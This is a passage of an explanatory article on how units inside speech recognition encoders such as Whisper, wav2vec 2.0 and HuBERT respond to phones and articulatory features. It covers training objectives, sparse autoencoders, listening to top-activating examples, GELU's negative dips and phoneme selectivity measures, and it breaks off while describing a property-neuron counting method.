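# Units for phones and articulatory features in speech recognition encoders

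## Speech sounds, articulatory features and the encoders studied

A speech encoder is the part of a speech model that turns audio into a sequence of vectors, about one for every 20 milliseconds, each a list of several hundred numbers. Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are well-known examples. Their developers trained them without labels for individual speech sounds, but some of the numbers inside them, called units, rise when one sound occurs, and others follow a wider class, such as vowels or nasal consonants. Researchers want to know how many units represent a speech sound, and whether the units represent whole sounds or the properties that sounds share. They also ask whether an encoder uses the same units for different languages, and what errors a recogniser makes without them.

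### Phones, phonemes and features

A phone is a speech sound as someone pronounces it. Linguists write it in square brackets, so [b] is the first sound of *bay*. English spelling is a poor guide to phones. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of the letter *c*, which stands for [k] in *cougar* and [s] in *cell*. A phoneme is a class of phones that a language treats as one distinctive unit, and linguists write it between slashes. Most Americans pronounce the middle consonant of *water* as a quick tap of the tongue, a different phone from the [t] in *tea*. Both belong to the English phoneme /t/, because swapping one for the other never produces a different word.

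Articulatory features describe how a speaker makes a phone. Voicing is the vibration of the vocal folds, present in [b], [d] and [z] and absent in [p], [t] and [s]. Nasality comes from lowering the velum, the soft flap at the back of the palate, so that air escapes through the nose. Place of articulation is the point where the speaker narrows or closes the mouth. It is the two lips for [p], the alveolar ridge behind the upper teeth for [t], and the velum for [k]. Manner is the kind of narrowing or closure. A stop such as [t] blocks the air completely for a moment, while a fricative such as [s] leaves a gap so narrow that the air hisses through it. For vowels, the usual features are how high the tongue is, how far forward its highest point is, and whether the lips are rounded.

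Six English consonants are enough to illustrate the system. "Labial" means that the lips make the closure, and "coronal" means that the tip or blade of the tongue makes it.

| Phone | Voice | Nasal | Labial | Coronal | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [p] | − | − | + | − | voiceless bilabial stop |
| [b] | + | − | + | − | voiced bilabial stop |
| [t] | − | − | − | + | voiceless alveolar stop |
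| [d] | + | − | − | + | voiced alveolar stop |
| [m] | + | + | + | − | bilabial nasal |
| [n] | + | + | − | + | alveolar nasal |

All six sounds block the flow of air through the mouth, so a column for that aspect of manner would have the same value in every row. [b] differs from [p] only in voicing, as [d] does from [t]. Phonologists call a set of sounds that share a short list of values a natural class. The nasals [m] and [n] form one, and so do the voiced sounds in the table, [b], [d], [m] and [n]. An encoder could have six detectors for these sounds, one per phone, or it could have three, for voicing, nasality and place, and identify each phone by their combination. A unit that responded only to [p] and [n] would fit neither scheme.

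PanPhon is a database of feature values for speech sounds, with a Python package for using it. Mortensen, Littell and colleagues (2016), in *PanPhon*, listed 5,395 symbols of the International Phonetic Alphabet and gave each one a value of +, − or 0 for each of 21 features, where 0 means that the feature does not apply. For example, /p/ has a plus for consonantal, labial and anterior (a constriction in the front of the mouth) and a minus for voice and nasal. The aspirated [pʰ] of English *pin*, which is pronounced with a puff of breath, differs from /p/ only in its value for "spread glottis". The package's documentation, PanPhon's *Tools for using the International Phonetic Alphabet with phonological features*, lists a twenty-second feature, for clicks.

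Phonologists justify these features with evidence from human languages, independently of neural networks. Mortensen and colleagues give an example from Turkish, where the plural of *ip* (rope) is *ipler* and the plural of *kız* (girl) is *kızlar*. The vowel of the ending changes to match the vowel before it in one feature, whether the tongue is front or back. A rule stated in terms of whole vowels would have to list each case separately.

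The table has limits as a standard for judging encoders. Its designers chose an older, flat feature system because the branching structures of newer theories do not fit into a row of values, and they left out tone. The values describe symbols rather than recordings, so every [b] gets a plus for voice however weakly the speaker voiced it. The label "articulatory" is also inexact for some vowels. Jurafsky and Martin note that vowel height corresponds only roughly to tongue position and reflects acoustic facts more accurately. An encoder receives only audio, so a unit that responds to high vowels probably tracks a resonance in the sound.

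### Three ways to train an encoder

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that this supervision is called "weak" because transcripts found online may be inaccurate.

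The encoder's input is a log-mel spectrogram. The software measures the energy in 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly as listeners perceive pitch, in 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart, and takes the logarithm. Two convolution layers, which slide small filters along the time axis, turn these measurements into vectors of the model's width. The second layer moves two steps at a time, so the 3,000 windows of a 30-second segment become 1,500 frames of 20 milliseconds each. A stack of transformer blocks then processes the frames. Each block first mixes information between frames (attention) and then transforms each frame separately (the feedforward network). A second stack, the decoder, generates text from the result, and training adjusts both stacks to predict the transcript. Any training signal for separating [p] from [b] therefore comes indirectly, from the spelling of words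 like *pat* and *bat*.

wav2vec 2.0 needs no transcripts for its main training. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, fed the raw waveform, at 16,000 samples per second, into seven convolution layers. The strides of these layers multiply to 320 samples, which again gives one frame every 20 milliseconds. Before the frames reach the transformer, the training procedure masks about half of them, in spans that average 299 milliseconds, by putting one fixed learned vector in their place. The transformer has to work out from the surrounding audio what was there. Its output $c_t$ for a masked frame must resemble the true target $q_t$, a version of the original frame rounded to an entry in a learned codebook, more than it resembles 100 distractors drawn from other masked frames of the same recording:

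$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q)/\kappa)}$$

Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, $Q_t$ contains the true target and the distractors, and $\kappa$ is a constant, 0.1, that sharpens the comparison. An encoder that could not tell the 101 candidates apart would have a loss of ln 101, about 4.6. The distractors share the target's speaker and microphone, so the encoder lowers the loss mainly by predicting which sound belongs in the gap rather than by identifying the speaker. A second term in the loss keeps the model from using only a few codebook entries.

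Baevski and colleagues then fine-tuned the larger version of the model on ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 recordings). With a separate language model to help choose the words, it got 4.8% of words wrong on clean test recordings and 8.2% on harder ones. Ten minutes can hardly be enough to learn the sounds of English from nothing, so the encoder must have separated most of them before fine-tuning.

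HuBERT keeps the waveform input, the convolutions and the masking, and replaces the contrastive task with a plain classification. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, first sorted all frames of the training audio into 100 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar vectors. The vectors at this point were simple acoustic measurements, 39 numbers per frame. The encoder then learned to predict the cluster $z_t$ of each masked frame from the partly masked recording $\tilde X$:

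$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in \text{masked}} \log p(z_t \mid \tilde X, t)$$

For a second round, Hsu and colleagues clustered vectors from the trained encoder's sixth block into 500 groups and trained a new encoder to predict the groups. This can work even if the clusters don't match phones, and the team argues that consistent targets matter more than correct ones.

Phone labels did influence one choice in HuBERT's training, however. Lin, Lee and Tang (2022), in *MelHuBERT*, report that the layer for the second round was chosen by how well each layer's clusters matched phones, and they no longer consider a procedure that relies on such labels unsupervised. The labels never entered the loss, so apart from that choice, HuBERT's phone-like units seem to have arisen without phone supervision.

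Two models related to HuBERT appear often in this research. WavLM (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is trained to predict the clusters of the original speech even when noise or a second voice has been added to the recording. It also has a modified attention mechanism and was trained on 94,000 hours of audio, compared with 60,000 for the larger HuBERT models. MelHuBERT, by Lin, Lee and Tang, replaces HuBERT's convolutions with a 40-band mel spectrogram, joins neighbouring 10-millisecond windows in pairs, and simplifies the loss. It needs about a third less computation per second of speech. After two rounds of training on 360 hours, its phone error rate was 8.6%, compared with 8.1% for a HuBERT trained the same way, which is close enough that findings about one probably carry over to the other.

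The models come in several sizes. The last two columns count the neurons of the feedforward networks.

| Encoder | Blocks | Width | Neurons per block | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 4 | 384 | 1,536 | 6,144 |
| Whisper small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Whisper large | 32 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 163,840 |
| wav2vec 2.0 BASE, HuBERT BASE, MelHuBERT | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
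| wav2vec 2.0 LARGE, HuBERT LARGE | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
| HuBERT X-LARGE | 48 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 245,760 |

### Neurons and directions

The feedforward network in each block takes the vector $x$ of one frame, expands it to four times its width, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks it back. Leaving out constant terms, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, write it as

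$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xW_1^{\top})\,W_2$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ each have one row per neuron. A neuron is one coordinate of the wide hidden vector in the middle. Writing $k_i$ for row $i$ of the first matrix and $v_i$ for row $i$ of the second, neuron $i$ has the activation $a_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$, and the network's output is the sum of all the $a_i v_i$. So each neuron checks the frame for one pattern and, to the extent that it finds it, adds one fixed vector to the output. Deleting a neuron means deleting that one contribution, which makes removal experiments easy to set up.

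The block adds this output to the vector that came in. Interpretability researchers call the running sum that passes from block to block the residual stream. It has 768 coordinates in the BASE models, but there is little reason to expect any single one to mean something. Sadov's *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* explains why, following an argument from researchers at Anthropic. The blocks read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix to undo the rotation. Setting aside the normalisation steps, the model would compute exactly what it did before, although every coordinate would hold a different mixture of the original ones. In practice, the model can still favour the original axes slightly, because common training algorithms scale their updates coordinate by coordinate.

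The hidden layer of the feedforward network can't be rotated freely in this way, because the function $f$, usually GELU in these models, acts on each coordinate separately. GELU passes large positive values almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones into the range between about −0.17 and 0. A simpler function that sets negative values to zero shows why rotation matters. Applied to the vector (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Since the results differ, the choice of axes matters, and training can give a pattern its own neuron. It doesn't have to, so only observation can show whether single neurons respond to single phones.

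Superposition is one reason a single unit might not correspond to a single phone or articulatory feature. On this hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. For example, three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three properties with two coordinates. It is easy to tell which property is present if only one occurs at a time, but properties that occur together interfere with each other. A single coordinate, or neuron, also responds to more than one property, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

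English recognition experiments commonly distinguish about 39 phone classes, and each block of a BASE model has 3,072 neurons, so an encoder would not need superposition to represent phones alone. But the same neurons also have to handle speakers, pitch, noise, neighbouring sounds and whatever the encoder represents about words.

### Sparse autoencoders

If directions carry the meaning and coordinates do not, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that they train on stored activation vectors from one layer, leaving the speech model itself unchanged. In the notation of Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, slightly adapted, it computes

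$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step encodes the activation $x$ as a longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero. The second rebuilds an approximation $\hat x$ from it. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one dictionary unit, which has an activation on every frame and a fixed direction, its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises the reconstruction error

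$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2$$

This alone would not produce sparse codes. One remedy is to add an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$, which discourages active entries. Because the penalty grows with the size of an entry, it also pushes useful activations below their proper values. The alternative, top-k, uses no penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ for each frame and sets the rest to zero. Aparin and colleagues used a variant that applies the limit to a whole batch of frames, so that complicated frames can use more entries than simple ones. They allowed an average of 50 active entries per frame and made the dictionary eight times as wide as the layer, or 6,144 units for a width of 768. In Sadov's experiments with Whisper, L1 training tended to reconstruct the activations more accurately, and top-k training was more stable.

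No term in either version refers to phones. If a dictionary unit responds only to [m], that is a result of the statistics of the activations, though the size of the dictionary also has an effect. Sadov's first dictionary for Whisper tiny had 200 entries, fewer than the 384 coordinates of the layer it described, and he suspected that this was too few for every sound to have its own entry.

### Labels and error rates

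To tell whether a neuron or a dictionary unit responds to [m], a researcher has to know which frames contain [m]. Forced alignment provides these labels. Given a recording and its transcript, the aligner looks up each word in a pronunciation dictionary to get a sequence of phones, then uses an acoustic model to find the most probable start and end of each phone in that fixed order. Each 20-millisecond frame gets the label of the phone that covers it. Lin, Lee and Tang used the Montreal Forced Aligner, a common tool for this.

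Labels from forced alignment have two weaknesses. First, boundaries can be misplaced. A [b] that lasts 60 milliseconds covers three frames, so a boundary that is off by 20 milliseconds mislabels one of them. Second, the aligner relies on a dictionary of standard pronunciations. The dictionary lists *water* with a [t], so the aligner labels the frames as [t] even where the speaker used a tap. The labels are therefore closer to phonemes than to phones, even when a paper writes them in the square brackets used for phones.

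Most of the material comes from two collections of English recordings. TIMIT contains 6,300 read sentences from 630 speakers, about five hours of speech, with hand-corrected phone boundaries. LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of volunteers reading audiobooks. It has transcripts but no phone labels, and is divided into an easier "clean" part and a harder "other" part.

The usual measures of recognition are the phone error rate and the word error rate. Both count the substitutions $S$, deletions $D$ and insertions $I$ that separate the model's output from a reference transcript with $N$ phones or words:

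$$\text{error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the reference is *the bat sat down* and the model outputs *the pat sat*. The output has one substitution and one deletion against four reference words, so the word error rate is 50%. The reference has eleven phones, [dh ax b ae t s ae t d aw n]. The model replaced [b] with [p] and dropped the last three, so the phone error rate is 4/11, or 36%. Replacing [b] with [p] changes only one articulatory feature, voicing, but adds 1/11 to the phone error rate and 1/4 to the word error rate.

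Jurafsky and Martin's *Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives word error rates of 1.4% for good systems on clean LibriSpeech and 25.5% on recordings of dinner parties. Small differences between studies can come from the scoring. Radford and colleagues found that standardising spelling and punctuation before scoring cut Whisper's measured error rate by up to half on some datasets.

Word error rates also depend on the language model used with the encoder. When Baevski and colleagues fine-tuned their BASE model on ten minutes of speech, its error rate on the harder test recordings was 15.6% with a language model based on four-word sequences. The same encoder had an error rate of 12.9% with a transformer language model. A language model that assigns a higher probability to *the bat sat down* than to *the pat sat down* can compensate for a lost voicing distinction, so damage to an encoder's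 phone units may be larger than the word error rate suggests.

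## Listening to what excites a single neuron

The simplest way to find out what a neuron responds to is to listen to the audio that activates it most, which requires no phone labels or error rates. A researcher runs thousands of short recordings through the encoder, stores the neuron's activation on every frame, and ranks the recordings by their highest activation. The recordings at the top are the neuron's top-activating examples, and the researcher plays the audio around each one's peak. If the peaks all fall on the [m] of words like *summer*, *maybe* and *home*, the researcher labels the neuron "m". Researchers had used top-activating examples to study image and text models for years before anyone tried them on Whisper.

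Sorting by the single highest frame suits speech sounds because they are short. For a model that answers questions about audio, Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, instead multiplied a unit's mean activation over a clip by the fraction of time steps on which it was active, because a brief peak may not reflect how the whole clip sounds. On everyday sounds, this score gave better labels than either factor alone. It would probably work badly for phones. An [m] of 60 milliseconds covers 3 of the 100 frames in a two-second clip. A neuron with an activation of 4 on those frames and 0 elsewhere would score 0.12 × 0.03, or 0.0036. A faint hum that kept the same neuron at 0.2 throughout would score 0.2 and rank far higher.

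### Fifty neurons in Whisper tiny

Ellena Reid started this line of work on Whisper with *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (2023). She ran 10,000 two-second audio clips through Whisper tiny and labelled the first 50 of the 1,536 neurons in the third of the encoder's four blocks (block 2 in the code, which counts from zero). She amplified the audio around each activation peak to make the sounds easier to pick out.

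Reid labeled 37 of the 50 neurons with a speech sound or a sequence of sounds, labeled 3 with noise or a microphone sound, and left 10 unlabeled. The labels are grouped by kind below.

| Kind of label | Neurons | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| One consonant | 17 | w (three times), l, p, th (twice each), m, n, r, s, d, g, q, ch |
| One vowel | 6 | I (three times), i (twice), a |
| Several sounds | 8 | j/ch/sh, c/q, b/d, e/a, e/i, u/A, A/E/I, "vowels" |
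| Sequence or word | 6 | is, the, st, air, eer, or/all |
| Noise | 3 | noise (twice), microphone turning on |
| None | 10 | |

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the first 50 are about as good as a random sample. If so, the same listener would probably give speech labels to between 60% and 84% of all neurons in the layer.

The labels are English spellings, so it is not always clear which phone Reid heard. "Th" could be the first sound of *thin* or of *this*, and "g" the first sound of *go* or of *gem*. Both letters in "c/q" can spell [k], so that neuron may belong with the single consonants. The label also suggests that the neuron follows sound rather than spelling, even though the model learned from transcripts. The capital "I" is probably the vowel of *time* and *try*, since Reid gives those examples for the same label elsewhere. Reid labels neuron 16 with a capital "I"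 on her own site but with a lowercase "l" in the version she posted on the forum LessWrong as EllenaR (2023).

No neuron has the label "t" on its own, and none has "f", "v", "z" or "h", though these are common sounds. These gaps mean little in a sample of 50 neurons out of 1,536, and Reid did find an "f" neuron in the last block. The repeated labels are more informative, because three "w" neurons in such a small sample make it unlikely that the encoder has exactly one neuron per phone. The three may still differ in ways the label doesn't show. For example, one may respond mainly at the start of a word and another after a consonant.

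What neurons respond to also seems to vary with depth. In a comment under her post, EllenaR wrote that she found nothing "listenable" in the first two blocks, and guessed that neurons there respond to frequency patterns that people do not recognise as sounds. From the last block, she presented the "f" neuron, one for "said" and one for "way" or "wait".

### Clips from further down the list

Reid also listened to clips that activated a neuron less strongly. Neuron 1 had seemed to respond to a single sound, but across the range of activations she heard "sh", "ch" and "j". Neuron 3 responded to "c" and, at other activation levels, to "g". She concluded that both neurons were polysemantic.

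The sounds of neuron 1 are [ʃ] as in *ship*, [tʃ] as in *chip* and [dʒ] as in *jump*. Speakers make all three with a hiss, and with the tongue just behind the alveolar ridge. [k] and [g], the likely sounds of neuron 3, have the same place and manner of articulation and differ only in voicing. Both sets are natural classes, so each neuron could be responding to a single articulatory class rather than a phone.

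When Sadov repeated the test on neuron 1, he heard "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr" at lower levels. He was less inclined than Reid to call this polysemantic, because all of these sound a little like "j". High activations might mean that a "j" is almost certain, and lower ones that it is less certain. "Tr" and "dr" fit this pattern well in North American speech, where /t/ and /d/ change before /r/, so that *tree* and *dream* sound more like [tʃɹi] and [dʒɹim]. Magloughlin (2018) studied this change in */tɹ/ and /dɹ/ in North American English*. That leaves only [s], which also has a hiss but is made further forward in the mouth.

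However, Sadov's reading differs from tuning to an articulatory class. A neuron that detected the class of [k] and [g] should respond about equally to both, while a [k] detector should respond strongly to [k], more weakly to the similar [g], and hardly at all to [m]. Reid's results for neuron 3 point more towards a [k] detector, since "c" dominated the top examples and "g" appeared only when she looked at other levels. But loudness and neighbouring vowels also affect activations, and separating these influences would require averaging over many labelled examples of each phone rather than listening to a few clips per level.

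None of the 37 speech labels clearly mixes unrelated sounds. Every label with several sounds contains only vowels or only consonants, except "or/all", whose two sequences begin with similar vowels. But this doesn't show that polysemantic neurons are rare in this layer. If a neuron responded to [p], [n] and a slamming door, a listener would hear nothing in common among its top examples and might well leave it unlabeled, as Reid did with ten of the 50 neurons.

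Studies of image models have also found that a label can fit a neuron's top examples but not those that activate it less strongly. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), the labels of the most interpretable neurons matched the top 0.1% of images well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to them. Labels for simple properties such as colours remained more accurate across this wider range than labels for complex ones. Phones are arguably closer to colours than to complex properties, so their labels may also remain fairly accurate. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) adds that image networks use several ranges of activation in their decisions, so lower activations are not just noise.

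### Why negative activations also fall on [m]

Sadov built a viewer, *FREUD*, that displays spectrograms of the top examples, with green bars over the frames where the neuron is most active. For the first 50 neurons, the examples agreed with Reid's table, but Sadov could see the table, so this was not a blind test. Reid heard neuron 38's examples as a microphone turning on, while Sadov, in the viewer's documentation, tentatively described them as the start of an exclamation. Both descriptions could fit a neuron that responds to a sudden onset of sound.

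He then searched for the most negative activations and found that neuron 0's also fell on [m]. If the neuron measured how much a frame sounds like [m], they should have fallen on the frames that sound least like it. According to the *FREUD* documentation, the other neurons in the table appear to behave the same way. For neuron 1, Sadov noticed values between −0.17 and −0.15 on both sides of strong positive peaks and called this "bookending". He considered it stronger evidence than Reid's range test that the neurons do not represent phones linearly.

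The shape of the GELU function offers a simpler explanation. The Whisper code that Sadov reproduces shows that these activations are GELU outputs. Let $u$ be the neuron's input, that is, how well the frame matches the neuron's pattern. Then

$$\mathrm{GELU}(u) = u\,\Phi(u)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $u$. For a large negative input, $\Phi(u)$ shrinks towards zero much faster than $u$ grows, so the output is almost 0. For negative inputs closer to zero, the output dips further below zero, and its lowest point is where the slope is zero:

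$$\Phi(u) + u\,\varphi(u) = 0$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density. At $u = -0.75$ the left side is 0.227 − 0.75 × 0.301, which is close to zero. Lee (2023), in *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning*, gives the same minimum, an output of about −0.17 at an input of about −0.75. The function therefore falls before it rises. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016), the paper that introduced the function, notes this and suggests it may help networks approximate complicated functions.

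Suppose a speaker says *summer*, and the input to an "m" neuron rises as the [m] begins and falls as it ends. The inputs below are invented, and the outputs follow from the formula.

| Frame | Input $u$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0 | −0.004 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.95 |
| 7 | −0.7 | −0.17 |
| 8 | −2.0 | −0.05 |
| 9 | −3.0 | −0.004 |

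The input has one smooth peak, but the output dips on either side of it. The frames least like [m], at the two ends, have outputs near zero. The most negative outputs come from frames 3 and 7, at the edges of the [m], where the match is partial. A GELU neuron's output can't go below −0.17, so a search for the most negative activations finds inputs near −0.75 rather than the sounds that match worst. Sadov's range of −0.17 to −0.15 corresponds to inputs between about −1.1 and −0.5, at the bottom of the curve.

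This would also explain the negative activations of neuron 1 with no peak nearby. Sadov found them mostly on "s", and sometimes on "r" and "t". These sounds may partly match the neuron's pattern, enough to raise the input to about −0.75 but not above zero.

The explanation is likely, but neither Reid nor Sadov tested it. Because frames are 20 milliseconds apart, the input can jump from −2 to 1.5 in one step and miss the dip, so some peaks should have no bookends. Recording the neuron's inputs instead of its outputs would test the explanation. If the GELU curve is responsible, the inputs should rise and fall smoothly around each [m]. If the inputs also dip just before and after the peak, the encoder is doing something else, such as sharpening the boundaries between sounds. The dips are small in either case. In the example, the neuron adds −0.17 times its output vector at the edges of the [m]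 and 4 times that vector in the middle.

The dips could still mislead methods that use the lowest activations as a contrast. *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) automates the labelling of neurons in models that classify everyday sounds. The program captions every clip, has a language model summarise what the top clips have in common, and deletes any statement that is also true of the clips with the lowest activations. If someone applied this to GELU outputs, the lowest clips for an "m" neuron would also contain [m], and the program might delete the correct label.

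In many recent text models, each neuron multiplies two inputs and can have a large output of either sign, so negative activations deserve more attention there. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a viewer for such neurons that lists examples for each combination of signs and counts how often each combination occurs. One neuron in the study had a negative output at least two thirds of the time. Whisper's neurons cannot have large negative outputs, but the counts would be just as useful for them.

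### Beyond the highest peaks

Reid's 10,000 clips contain about a million frames. Someone who listens to ten peaks per neuron hears one frame in 100,000, plus a little context. If [m] takes up 2% of the audio, that is 20,000 frames. The neuron might be active on all of them, or only on those from a few people who speak loudly. It might also be active on 50,000 frames of other sounds, but too weakly to reach the top of the list. The listener can't tell from the top examples how often the neuron responds to other sounds or how many instances of [m] it misses.

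What seems to excite a neuron also depends on the recordings searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections of sentences for those that most activated single coordinates in the last layer of a text model. For one coordinate, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs in a set of Quora questions, and about dated historical events in a set from Wikipedia. On average, each coordinate had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. They then repeated the search with random directions. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions, compared with 80% for single coordinates and 14% for random sets of sentences. So a clear pattern in the top examples did not show that a coordinate was special.

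Neither Reid nor Sadov tried random directions in the feedforward layer. The *FREUD* documentation provides a partial substitute. It reports that single coordinates of the residual stream in the same block do not have recognisable sounds as their top examples, which is some evidence that listeners don't simply hear phones in any set of clips. Sadov's search of LibriSpeech also makes it less likely that Reid's labels depend on her particular clips, although Reid's post does not name the source of those clips. Reid warned that real recordings may bias the labels, and suggested instead generating audio by adjusting a signal until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible.

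The labels might also not be as clear in wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, which are self-supervised, as in Whisper, whose training was supervised. In the sound classifiers that Wu and colleagues compared, neurons became more specialised with supervised training and more polysemantic with self-supervised training.

Finally, listening only identifies the input that activates a neuron. The neuron affects the transcript through the vector it adds to the residual stream, and later blocks may not use that vector. Researchers have to change the neuron's activation to test whether it affects the transcript. In *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026), amplifying at most 200 of an encoder's 163,840 neurons made a model's answers about audio substantially more accurate, and Sadov made "th" disappear from parts of a transcript by turning down one dictionary unit. Neither he nor Reid reported such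 an experiment for any of the 50 neurons in the table.

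## Counting the neurons that respond to each phone

Once every frame has a phone label, a program can check how a neuron responds to all the frames, not just its top examples. Researchers were doing this with speech recognisers eight years before Reid studied Whisper, and they took their first method from neuroscience.

### Selectivity in earlier recognisers

*Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories* (Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani, 2015) examines a network trained to identify the phoneme in a short stretch of speech. The network has five hidden layers, each with 256 nodes (neurons). The paper describes what each node responds to with a phoneme selectivity index, which neuroscientists use for electrodes on the surface of the brain.

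*A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding* sets out the calculation. The program finds every instance of a phoneme in the recordings and notes the node's largest response during each one. It then compares the phonemes two at a time with a rank-sum test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be higher than another. The index of node $j$ for phoneme $k$ is the number of other phonemes that $k$ beats at a significance level of 0.01:

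$$\mathrm{PSI}_j(k) = \#\{\, l \neq k : \text{node } j \text{ responds significantly more to } k \text{ than to } l \,\}$$

With 33 phonemes, the index runs from 0 to 32. With only the six consonants [p], [b], [t], [d], [m] and [n], it would run from 0 to 5, and four imaginary nodes would have these scores:

| Node | [p] | [b] | [t] | [d] | [m] | [n] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to [m] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
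| Responds equally to both nasals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Responds equally to all voiced sounds | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Responds most to [m], a little less to [n], then [b], then [d] | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The first three rows are easy to read. The last is harder because the index depends on the order of the responses, not their size. A node that responded strongly to [m] and barely to [n], [b] and [d] would have the same row if the small differences passed the test, and smaller differences pass when there are more recordings. The index also depends on which differences are counted. In *The auditory representation of speech sounds in human motor cortex*, it counts differences in either direction, so an electrode that responded to every phone except [m] would score as high for [m] as one that responded only to [m].

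Nagamine and colleagues found nodes selective for particular manners and places of articulation from the first hidden layer on, and this selectivity became more explicit in deeper layers. Nodes that preferred the same articulatory feature responded to different examples of it. The same may be true of the three neurons labeled "w" among Reid's 50 from Whisper.

Räsänen, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2016), in *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*, trained the same kind of network on TIMIT. Each layer, taken as a whole, again separated the phones better the deeper it was. But the team also measured how many bits of information each node carried about the phone, and found fewer highly informative nodes in the deeper layers. They concluded that these layers spread each phone over many nodes, and that the same nodes help to represent several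 phones.

The measurement doesn't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. They used mutual information, which favours nodes that divide the frames evenly. If half of the frames are voiced, a perfect voicing detector carries 1 bit, while a perfect detector for one of 39 equally common phones carries only 0.17 bits. Nodes that became more specialised with depth would therefore also seem less informative.

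*Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2020) extends a simpler measure introduced in *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (Krug, Knaebel and Stober, 2018). The idea comes from electroencephalography, where researchers play the same stimulus many times, line up the recordings at its onset and average them so that unrelated brain activity cancels out. A neural network always responds to the same input in the same way, so Krug and Stober averaged over speakers and contexts instead.

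Their recogniser had 11 convolution layers and wrote letters rather than phonemes. For each phoneme, they lined up the excerpts at the moment that mattered most for the predicted letter, which they found by multiplying a layer's activations by the gradient (how much the letter's score would change if an activation changed slightly). The profile of neuron $n$ for phoneme $k$, at time $t$ from that moment, is then

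$$P_n(t \mid k) = g_n(t \mid k)\,\bigl[\bar a_n(t \mid k) - \bar a_n(t)\bigr]$$

Here $\bar a_n(t \mid k)$ is the average activation for the phoneme, $\bar a_n(t)$ is the average over all the data, and $g_n$ is the average gradient, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The subtraction removes neurons that are equally active for everything, and the gradient suppresses activity that doesn't affect the output. Unlike the selectivity index, a profile keeps the size of the response, but one has to compare profiles to tell whether a neuron with a large response for [m] has an equally large one for [n].

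In the second layer, Krug and Stober took the five neurons with the largest profiles for the vowel of *bat* and computed an artificial input to excite all five. This input had energy around 700 and 1,900 Hz, the resonances of that vowel. They used a group of neurons rather than single ones because they expected selectivity for a phoneme to be spread over several. When they grouped the phonemes by profile, recognisable categories appeared only from layer 10 on.

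### From active neurons to property neurons

Lin and colleagues made the first detailed count for an encoder like HuBERT. They worked mainly with MelHuBERT and took their labels from forced alignment. Their method has four steps.

GELU has no obvious point at which a neuron switches on, so they rank the 3,072 neurons of a block on each frame by the absolute value of their output and count the top 1%, about 31 neurons, as active. Negative outputs can count too, but with GELU they are so small that they reach the top 1% only on frames where fewer than 31 neurons have larger positive outputs.

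The next step gives each phone a set of neurons. Let $p_j(k)$ be the share of frames with label $k$ on which neuron $j$ is active. The set for phone $k$ is

$$S_k = \{\, j : p_j(k) > 1\% \,\}$$

The threshold is the chance level. About 1% of neurons are active on each frame, so the average neuron is active on about 1% of any phone's frames. Lin and colleagues write each phone's set of neurons as a row of zeros and ones, with one digit per neuron, and call it the phone's activation pattern.

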